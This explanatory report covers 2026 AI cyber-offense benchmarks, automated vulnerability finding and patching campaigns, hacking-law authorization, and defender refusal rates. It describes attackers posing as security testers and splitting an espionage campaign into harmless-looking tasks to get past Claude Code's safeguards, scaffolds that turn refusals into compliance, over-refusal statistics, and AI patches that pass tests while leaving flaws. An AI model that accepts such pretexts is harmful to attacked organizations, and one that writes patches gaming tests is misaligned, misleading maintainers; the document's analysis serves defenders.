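In November 2026 Irregular tested GPT-6 Cyber on 288 challenges. The model solved 90, while Astra solved 96, a difference too small to tell us much. Neither model succeeded against a fully hardened target. Astra's share fell from 38% in the earlier round to 33%, but this doesn't mean the model got worse, because Irregular changes the challenges as software makers release patches. Irregular warns against comparing results from different versions of the benchmark.

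*ExploitGym* (2026) tests a narrower skill, because the model starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and only has to develop the exploit. The benchmark contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. Security protections can be switched on and off to measure how much each one hinders the model. In its first tests, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (about 13%).

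By November, GPT-6 Cyber had scored 48.5%, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI's previous security model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the settings were similar, the best score has almost tripled since May.

| Model | ExploitGym | FrontierCyber, September | FrontierCyber, November | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 34 of 226 | – | Failed every run |
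| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 86 of 226 | 96 of 288 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | – | 90 of 288 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is more than double its score on ExploitGym, even though OpenAI describes ExploitBench as harder because it leaves more of V8's protections on and gives the model less information about the flaw. Part of the gap may come from flaws that Astra had already seen in training, since it scored only 39.0% on OpenAI's newer set of V8 flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. The newer set is small, but its scores are probably a better guide to how the models would handle an unfamiliar flaw.

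### How a Critical model can fail against hardened targets

OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, a level it defines by success against hardened systems, but Irregular found no such success against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be right because they measure different things.

OpenAI tests whether a model can do something at all, given the best tools and plenty of time. Its browser test of Astra ran for more than a day. Irregular measures how often a model reaches a fixed goal on many systems within a set budget. For zero-days, a single success can cause great harm, since the same exploit may work on every unpatched copy of the software. Irregular's success rate is more useful to a company that wants to know whether its own well-protected server would survive an attack.

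The word "hardened" also covers a wide range of targets. OpenAI doesn't define it, and Irregular doesn't explain in its Astra results what makes a target *fully* hardened. OpenAI's experts saw Astra escape a browser sandbox, while the browser exploit Irregular described worked with the sandbox off. Zero Energy was a company network with good standard defenses, a different obstacle from a fully patched phone.

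The AI Security Institute believes its results support the Critical rating. Thesis9 explains that the institute points to the strategy route, which requires a new kind of attack. Zero Energy adds evidence for that route, whereas OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests had mainly supported the zero-day route. But the strategy route requires an end-to-end attack, and the misconfiguration let the models skip part of the first stage.

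Astra can clearly carry an attack much further than GPT-5.6 Sol, wherever exactly the Critical line falls. OpenAI rated Sol High because it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Sol then failed every run on Zero Energy, which Astra solved every time.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests included a security team trying to stop the agent. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody was watching the alerts. When the institute tested GPT-5.5 on its earlier ranges, it noted that they had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An intruder that sets off alarms can therefore do as well on these ranges as one that avoids them. In a real organization, alarms can lead defenders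 to stop an attack, and one of the two organizations that CISA's red team tested in 2026 stopped the intrusion within minutes.

There is some evidence that models have improved less at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's set of short tasks, Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it had perfect scores on the other two types of task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Sol was weak at operational security (not giving itself away) and did worse when it had to make quick decisions. On longer simulated operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. Irregular mentions adding alerts and monitoring to FrontierCyber as a possible extension.

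Simulated networks also have no employees to deceive, no cloud services and no customers who suffer if something breaks. A real company has more to search through, which makes an attack harder, but it also has more ways in, including its help desk. For an authorized tester, the customers matter most. Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can slow critical services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would, and that some tests can alter or delete data. An agent that succeeds in a range by trying everything would therefore be a poor tester for a hospital. Range results can overstate how useful a model is for lawful work, and they reveal little about the damage a careless attacker could do with it.

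### Organizations that cannot afford human testers

Lin and colleagues calculated that some configurations of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. These figures leave out the cost of the people who watched the agents during the study. Someone also has to separate valid findings from false leads and repair the flaws. When ARTEMIS ran on GPT-5, only 55% of its findings were valid. For a small organization without security staff, this work may be harder than paying for the test.

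Low cost matters partly because no single test finds everything. The ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities, but none found more than 13. Most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. An organization that can afford one human test a year could run an automated one after every major change to its systems, and might catch flaws that its human tester missed.

Automated penetration testing may not need a Critical model. The NCSC's account of recent attacks suggests that attackers mostly use familiar weaknesses, and the 2025 models in ARTEMIS already found serious flaws on a live network. Lin and colleagues have released ARTEMIS so that defenders can use it, but defenders still need access to a model that won't refuse the work.

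## Automated bug finding and patching

A penetration test gives the owner a list of flaws, but the owner is no safer until someone repairs them. If a flaw is in widely used software, its maintainers have to make the repair. AI developers want to automate repairs too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced new tools for defenders in June, with the goal of moving beyond finding flaws to "end-to-end patch automation".

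### From a suspicion to an installed fix

A repair takes seven steps: finding a suspected flaw, proving it is real, judging how severe it is, writing a fix, testing the fix, disclosing the flaw to the maintainer, and getting users to install the update. The order can vary, since outsiders often report a flaw before anyone has written a fix. A flaw that OpenAI found in Chrome's V8 engine with GPT-5.6-Cyber illustrates these steps.

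Security researchers spend most of their time reading code that turns out not to matter. The valuable part is noticing something suspicious, such as a program that checks an input's length in one place but not in another. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) calls this the moment of suspicion. In V8, the suspicious code was in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. It skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number.

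Suspicious code is often harmless because something else in the program blocks the attack. To prove the V8 flaw, someone had to write a script that used the oversized number as an array index. The compiler could then treat the index as valid and leave out its usual check, which let the script read or overwrite other objects' memory.

Its severity depends on how far an attacker could go next. V8 confines its objects to a sandboxed region of memory, so an attacker would generally need a second flaw to escape, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found one.

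A fix must then block the attack without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them privately to Google. Google fixed the conversion flaw and gave it a number in the CVE list, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Each copy of Chrome remained vulnerable until it updated.

In the autumn OpenAI automated the steps from finding flaws to writing patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, "scout" and "analyst" agents looked for flaws, and later stages validated them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and generated patches. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) that the first stage narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code. The agents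 then ruled out false candidates by writing prototype exploits and running them in isolated virtual machines. They developed the working prototypes into full exploits that could get past the kernel's usual protections.

### Why proving and testing need an attack

A proof of concept that only crashes the program is enough to demonstrate some flaws, but others have no harmless demonstration. For example, the convincing way to show that an ordinary user can get root access is to get it from an ordinary user's account.

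Judging a flaw's severity takes even more skill at attacking. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. A model that is bad at exploitation will therefore underrate some flaws. GPT-6 Cyber helped show that 30 known Firefox flaws were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

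Someone testing a fix without an exploit can confirm that the code has changed but has to infer that the flaw is closed. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses this task as its example of defensive work. To check a repair, a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered alternatives such as a version scanner and rules for searching logs. A version scanner can detect whether the patch is installed, but not whether it works. With fewer restrictions, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit to run against it.

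Testing a patch against one exploit may not be enough, because a bad patch can stop that attack and leave a slightly different one open. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for the password company 1Password in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026). They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws in software including Chrome and the Linux kernel. The maintainers had already fixed all six, so the researchers could compare each AI patch with a good one. They counted an AI patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

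Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behavior, add new flaws or hide old ones than to fix the known ones. Six cases are too few to support that conclusion, especially since they chose flaws with complicated fixes, and newer models have come out since. But the failures do show that testing a patch well requires trying to get around it, as a determined attacker would.

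This is why automated repair can fall under the "discovery and exploitation" clause of OpenAI's High threshold. A system that only produced crashes arguably would not, but the Linux system wrote root exploits for 948 flaws, even though its purpose was to produce patches.

### Repairs that need no exploit

Programmers can rewrite old code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, whose rules prevent most of the errors that let a program read or write outside its own memory. This removes those flaws without anyone having to find them or write exploits for them first.

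An easier method is to leave the code in its original language and have the compiler add the missing checks. In October 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an AI agent for security repairs, and had it apply this method to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. Attackers had used a memory flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones in 2023. Google DeepMind said the added checks would have made that flaw unexploitable.

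Fixes for known bug patterns don't necessarily need an exploit either. CodeQL, a code analysis tool, turns a program into a database that an auditor can search, for example to find every place where outside input reaches a command that runs other programs. In *The Augmented Auditor*, Tellier and Vincent (2026) note that CodeQL gives the same result each time but sometimes leaves hundreds of paths for a person to check. They have an AI model read only those paths. They prefer to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, within their own systems so that clients' code stays there. Pattern matching can also find important flaws. OpenAI's Codex flagged patterns that matched four of six vulnerabilities later confirmed in dnsmasq, a widely used piece of network software, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

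Adversarial review can remove false alarms without an exploit. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, 2026) describes its use at the internet company Cloudflare, where a finding is kept only if an attempt to refute it fails. A failed refutation is weaker evidence than a working exploit, but it may be enough for a small, obvious fix such as adding a missing length check.

Anthropic's work on Firefox is probably the best evidence for the counterclaim. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. But in several hundred attempts, the model turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice. A model can evidently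 help maintainers a great deal even if it is a weak attacker, provided the maintainers can judge the findings themselves.

Few projects have Mozilla's security staff, though. Rewriting a program as big as the Linux kernel, which has 40 million lines, is also slow, and a memory-safe language won't stop a programmer from forgetting to check a user's permissions. An overloaded maintainer still has to identify which flaws an attacker could use. The counterclaim therefore holds for prevention and routine clean-up, and a developer could offer a model for those jobs without giving users one that writes exploits. It holds much less well for sorting a backlog or checking an emergency patch.

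### What the campaigns have found

The US defense research agency DARPA ran a big public test called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws make scoring easy because the organizers know the right answer, which is seldom true of real software.

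In late 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database built into many phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. By August 2025, Google had announced a first batch of 20 flaws found by Big Sleep. A later Google system, CodeMender, writes patches and contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. Human researchers reviewed each patch before Google submitted it.

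Anthropic's models had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software by March 2026. A month later, the company's Claude Mythos Preview could also exploit the flaws it found. It produced working exploits 181 times in the Firefox exercise that Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed. In 29 more attempts it got partway, gaining control of some of the processor's registers. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 organizations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, its partnership for sharing security findings.

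OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026, according to TestingCatalog. Human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool automatically marked over 500,000 more. The automatic count is less convincing because a suspected flaw can disappear when code is changed for other reasons.

The company's project for open-source maintainers, Patch the Planet, relies more on people. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits confirm each issue, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and help write and test the patch before a maintainer sees it. They began with a five-day sprint on 19 projects, in which they found hundreds of issues and which led to dozens of merged patches. Even so, Mierczuk and colleagues used two Patch the Planet patches as a case study of the limits of AI repair.

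A patch can spoil an attack that somebody has already prepared. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest with prizes for hacking popular software, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. Contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries. The timing suggests that at least some of those entries depended on the flaw.

The biggest campaign is the Linux run of autumn 2026, in which OpenAI reproduced 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 to get root access. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, calculated that the run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each exploited flaw. Hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable exploit, according to OpenNET. Axios, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), reported that the system also used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

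OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with the 948 exploits, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. The older models may have found many of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber later reproduced.

The 948 flaws are less alarming than they sound because all of them are local, meaning an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to exploit them. Most of the exploits also depended on an ordinary Linux setup. In the locked-down configuration that Google uses for its kernel hacking contest, OpenAI's system got root with only 21. That is still remarkable, since all the contestants together had demonstrated 26 such exploits in 2026.

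GPT-6 Cyber also helped develop exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library used by Node.js and other software. The exploits could run code remotely in affected programs, so one of them may matter more than dozens of the Linux flaws.

### How many flaws get fixed

A true fix rate needs the number of confirmed flaws and the number repaired by a certain date. Few campaigns publish both.

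| Campaign | Found | Fixed, or sent for fixing |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, 2025 | 54 planted flaws | 43 patched |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 22 flaws | All those in the JavaScript engine fixed in the next version |
| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | – | Over 70,000 marked fixed by people |
| Patch the Planet, first sprint | Hundreds of issues | Dozens of patches merged |
| OpenAI's Linux run | 1,724 flaws | 304 sent to maintainers with proposed patches |
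| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 high-severity flaws | Fixes begun |

The DARPA systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, but nobody had to persuade a maintainer to accept the patches or a user to install them. In the Linux run, the 304 critical findings that OpenAI has disclosed so far are about 18% of the flaws it reproduced. The share repaired can't be higher unless maintainers found some of the others themselves. OpenAI had generated patches for all 948 exploitable flaws, so writing patches didn't delay the rest. Someone has to check each patch and take responsibility for it, and the kernel's maintainers can handle only so many at once.

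The fix rate can be low shortly after a campaign even if maintainers are working quickly. OpenAI says the Linux maintainers are moving quickly, and the 81 Firefox flaws were only weeks old when Mozilla started shipping fixes. Fix rates also fall whenever a better model adds a batch of new findings, even if maintainers are repairing more flaws than before. The number of serious flaws still open after, say, 90 days would be more informative and is what matters to an attacker.

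### What maintainers say about the load

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and an AI-generated bug report takes far longer to check than to send. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that maintainers face more reports with the same limited time.

Linux is the clearest case. By September 2026 its maintainers were describing themselves as "completely overwhelmed", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. That month Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, published a graph of the steep rise in the kernel's CVEs, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). The rise partly reflects progress, because the kernel project normally assigns a CVE number only once a fix exists. A record number of CVEs is therefore close to a record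 number of fixes, but it is a poor measure of how many reports are still waiting.

By November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, was suggesting that the worst of the flood of AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He made the remark within days of OpenAI's announcement of the Linux run, and hundreds of the flaws found in that run may not have reached the maintainers yet.

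AI contributions may also be shifting from bug reports to fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a recent kernel version. The maintainers of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. Including a good fix with a report saves the maintainer work, but a plausible wrong fix may be worse than none, since the maintainer has to notice the error, and Mierczuk and colleagues found that such patches can pass the tests.

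Working exploits also help defenders test patches. A maintainer can run one before and after applying a patch to see within minutes whether the patch stops it, which might otherwise take a day of reading.

### Outages from hurried patching

After maintainers publish a fix, every organization that uses the software has to decide how fast to install it. Waiting is risky because attackers can work backwards from the patch to the flaw. Google reported in November 2026 that criminals use AI models to do this, according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Installing the fix right away also carries risk, because an update that nobody has tested on a particular network can bring that network down.

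The US National Security Agency seems to have had this problem. In October 2026, AI helped uncover sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and authorities urged everyone to update. On November 17, an internal NSA network for classified information went offline. The agency attributed the outage to "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patching. The PHP updates also caused limited outages and delays elsewhere.

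The NSA outage was one of many that month, and only Clayton's account connects one of them to a flaw that AI had found. Microsoft traced its worldwide failure of November 11 partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been rolling out since the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The Federal Aviation Administration's network failure, which grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, was a separate malfunction. These failures show how much damage a faulty change can do even without an attacker, a point that Goldstein (2026) finds frightening in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*.

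Pressure to patch quickly is growing. On the day of the NSA outage, US authorities urged organizations to fix a critical Java flaw that the security company Calif had found with the help of AI. A bank that runs both Java and PHP would have had two urgent updates to test within about a month, on top of its usual ones.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good at creating patches" as it is at exploiting bugs. If he is right, faster discovery will keep adding work to the slow steps that people do, such as reviewing code, testing updates and restarting machines. AI could also help with these steps by trying an update on a copy of the customer's network before installing it. The model would need to know the network's configuration well and run both the exploit and the customer's normal work on the copy.

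## Why a model cannot see authorization, and how often defenders are blocked

An engineer may lawfully run an exploit on their company's test server, but running it on a stranger's server is usually a crime. The difference is authorization, meaning consent from someone with authority over the system. In a professional test, the consent comes with a written scope that includes a time window. A tester who attacks the right server a day after the window closes has no authorization, and neither does one whose permission letter came from a manager with no power to give it.

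Two testers from the security company Coalfire ran into this problem in Iowa in September 2019. The state's court administrators had hired the company for a test that included physically entering court buildings. The two men had a letter confirming the job, but a county sheriff arrested them at a courthouse at night because the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. The state and the company later disagreed about what the contract covered. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a few months.

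### Authorization in American and British law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Congress never defined "without authorization", so courts have supplied much of its meaning. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database he was entitled to use for his job. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to obtain that information, whatever his reason for wanting it.

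Motive matters more when the US Justice Department decides whom to prosecute. In May 2022, the department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research, which it defined as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. The department added that calling something research won't protect people who act in bad faith, for example by finding flaws to extort the owners. The policy doesn't authorize anyone to enter a system. A company can still sue a researcher, and a state can still prosecute under its own laws.

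Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is meant to protect computer material "against unauthorised access or modification". Access is unauthorized if the person has neither the right to control that access nor consent from someone who has that right. The basic offense also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized. The Act contains no general defense for security research, so someone who breaks into a hospital's website to warn the hospital can still be guilty. In a 2020 survey reported by Computer Weekly, 80% of security professionals feared prosecution.

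In February 2026, the British Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed requiring the government to review whether a research defense was needed, within a year of a pending cyber bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May, the government announced that it would amend the Act. People briefed on the plan said the defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. They wouldn't be allowed to check whether the vulnerability was real, which owners routinely want to know before they act.

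Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they would have to carry out the tests personally. Officials put their number at about 300, or 0.4% of the sector's skilled workforce. The plan did not address AI agents, but the requirement to test personally would seem to exclude an autonomous tester such as ARTEMIS, even when an accredited person had set its scope. The government still planned to legislate through a National Security Bill. Over the summer, members of the House of Lords pressed for reform while debating a separate bill on cyber resilience, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

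The government reportedly worries that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. British industry groups argue that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble convicting cybercriminals as a result. AI developers have much the same worry as the government, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher as easily as anyone else. But a court can call the system's owner as a witness, examine the tester's records and take months to decide, while a model has to answer within seconds, before anything has happened, and usually with only one side's account.

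### Identity, profession and good intent

The British proposal would use a professional qualification to decide who gets legal protection. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected that such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act". A qualification is a poor guide to whether a particular test is lawful. A tester with a known identity, a valid certificate, twenty years' experience and good motives can still mistype one digit of a network address and attack a company that never consented. An anonymous teenager can be fully authorized if a company has invited the public to test its website and the teenager follows the company's rules.

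Good intent doesn't substitute for authorization either. Someone who breaks into a hospital's site to warn the hospital means well but has no permission, and the sergeant in *Van Buren* had authorized access even though his motive was bad.

Developers check identity and profession anyway, because they can do so in advance. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is an email telling a successful applicant that Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards for one organization's account and for the kinds of work the applicant had described, such as basic penetration testing. The email doesn't list the systems the applicant may test. An approval like this is valuable because it makes it less likely that the user is a criminal, but the model can't use it to determine whether the address in a request belongs to the user's current client.

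### Facts outside the conversation

A model has only the user's messages and files, the developer's instructions and the output of any tools it can run. Whether a test is authorized depends on who controls a server, whether a signature is real and whether the client has since withdrawn its consent. A more capable model will be better at spotting an inconsistent story, but it can't tell from a plausible sentence who owns a machine. Looking up the owner online is of limited help because the public record for a network address often names a hosting company, not the customer using the machine.

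A contract in a prompt can count against a request more reliably than in its favor. Suppose a user pastes in a signed contract and asks for an exploit against a server that the contract lists. The model can read the names, dates and address range, but it can't tell whether the signature is genuine, whether the signer had the authority to sign, or whether the user is the tester named in the contract or someone who found it in a stolen mailbox. The model could write an equally convincing contract itself in seconds. But if the contract covers one address range and the user asks for help with another, or if the testing window closed in March and it is now June, the model has a good reason to stop.

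Bug bounties raise a different difficulty, because even an honest researcher may not know what is authorized. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, with published rules on what they may test. The rules might include every site under the company's web domain but exclude "third-party services". If a researcher then finds a flaw in the company's help desk, which has an address under that domain but runs on a supplier's software, it is unclear whether the help desk is in scope. The company may never have thought about it, and verifying the researcher's identity wouldn't settle it. The best a model can do is point out the ambiguity and suggest asking the company before going further. Bounty rules can also be vague about how far to go. Showing that a customer database is exposed may be fine, while downloading it as proof may not be.

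Cloud computing splits authority between several parties. A client that rents a virtual server can consent to an attack on the software it has installed there. It can't consent for the cloud company, which owns the physical machine and the system that manages it, or for other customers whose virtual servers share the hardware. Large cloud companies publish rules on what their customers may test, and these generally forbid flooding a service with traffic. Cloud companies also reassign addresses. If the client shuts down a server on Tuesday, another customer may have its address by Friday. A tester working from Monday's list would then attack that customer's server, even though everyone involved was honest and the contract was valid when they signed it.

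Some attackers also pose as testers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. The operators told the model they worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

A real tester would describe the job in nearly the same words as an attacker posing as one, and might divide it into the same tasks. Attackers can therefore easily get help from a model that accepts claims of authorization. If developers train the model to reject those claims, it will also refuse some honest testers. Developers can instead have it ignore the claims and decide each request by how dangerous the help would be, but then a tester with a contract gets no more help than someone without one.

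### What OpenAI's completion rates measure

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have been getting high refusal rates from the leading models, but it gives no industry-wide figure. OpenAI has published some numbers of its own. In August 2026 it introduced an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often a model responds to requests about building exploit chains, bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a machine and other advanced work.

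| Model and form of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue is a tier of access for approved defenders in which OpenAI switches off the filters it runs around the model. Switching them off raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the obstacle on these requests was almost entirely the model's own training to refuse. A tester approved for Daybreak Blue would have gained little. OpenAI recommends the tier for other work, such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, where the filters may well matter more. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters can block legitimate defensive work, but the completion test doesn't measure how often.

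The table does not show that OpenAI wrongly refuses 98.5% of defenders. One example that OpenAI published is a request for the complete code of a macOS tool that gets around the prompts protecting Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. A red team might want this tool to imitate a criminal who steals people's login sessions, but an actual criminal might want it too. The request mentions no client, owner or scope, so nobody could tell from the text whether refusing it was an error.

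The test counts how often the model answers, not how much harm the answers could do. A 95% answer rate would be excellent if all the users were authorized testers but alarming if the model were open to the public.

A model that answers more often doesn't always do better work. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI thinks is because the newer model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. However, Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He credited both better reasoning and fewer refusals, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so his account can't show how much refusals alone had hindered his team.

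### Refusals at a student defense competition

To measure how often a safeguard wrongly blocks people, researchers need requests they know are legitimate. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They analyzed 2,390 single exchanges between the students and three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. Everyone at the competition had permission to be there, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

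The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained a term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. System hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, had the highest refusal rate of any task at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3% and vulnerability assessment at 22.7%. The models refused no requests about log analysis.

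When students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that stating a justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such statements with attackers' tricks. When they rewrote prompts to remove the mention of authorization but keep the technical request, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

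They also tested whether the models were simply reacting to a list of forbidden words. A program given only whether a prompt contained attack terms or claims of authorization predicted refusals barely better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another program used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, and predicted refusals well, scoring 0.83. The models apparently refused prompts whose general meaning resembled that of harmful ones. If so, students couldn't have solved the problem just by avoiding the word "exploit".

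These figures may be too high. The researchers detected refusals with a program that searched the answers for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer that said "this file is potentially malicious" would have counted as a refusal. This flaw probably inflated the rates for malware analysis and for prompts full of attack terms more than the others. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they labeled 35% as refusals, while the program had labeled 50%. If the program overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the overall rate would be about 8.5% instead of 12.2%.

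The authorization result also rests on few prompts. The published percentages imply that only 100 to 150 of the 2,390 prompts mentioned authorization. Campbell and colleagues report a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined such a mention with an attack term, but the percentages imply that there were only about ten of these. Their search for authorization also picked up phrases as weak as "our network" and "competition". Their example of a rewritten prompt changes "a cybersecurity competition try-out" to "a cybersecurity challenge", which does not seem to remove a claim of permission.

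The study gives decent evidence that stating authorization did not help with these models, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The models date from 2024, and developers have since retrained their models and added separate classifiers. Either change could have raised or lowered the rates.

Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to hurt autonomous agents most, because an agent can't rephrase its request and may fail without reporting it. That seems too strong, since a scaffold can detect a refusal and try again with different instructions. In the university test that Lin and colleagues ran, models refused the job in two scaffolds and accepted it inside ARTEMIS. The target and the permission were the same, which suggests that the framing of the task decided the outcome. This is hardly reassuring, because an attacker can write a scaffold too.

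### Newer reports from defenders

A case from 2026 offers a cleaner comparison, though it involves only one person. The writer of the AppSec Santa newsletter was studying a worm, a self-spreading program, that attackers had hidden in a hijacked version of a tool for the password manager Bitwarden. The worm searched victims' computers for the login tokens of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. The writer asked Claude Code to explain how the worm stole them. A classifier that Anthropic had introduced with its Opus 4.7 model in April blocked the question. Later that day, after Anthropic had approved the writer's account for security work, Claude Code gave a full technical answer to the same question.

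The worm and the wording had stayed the same, so the approval must have made the difference, though the author reconstructed the wording from memory. Legal authorization was hardly relevant, because nobody needs an owner's permission to read malware. Anthropic was presumably concerned about how someone might use the explanation, which could help a defender detect the worm or help a criminal write another. The author thought the request was rightly blocked.

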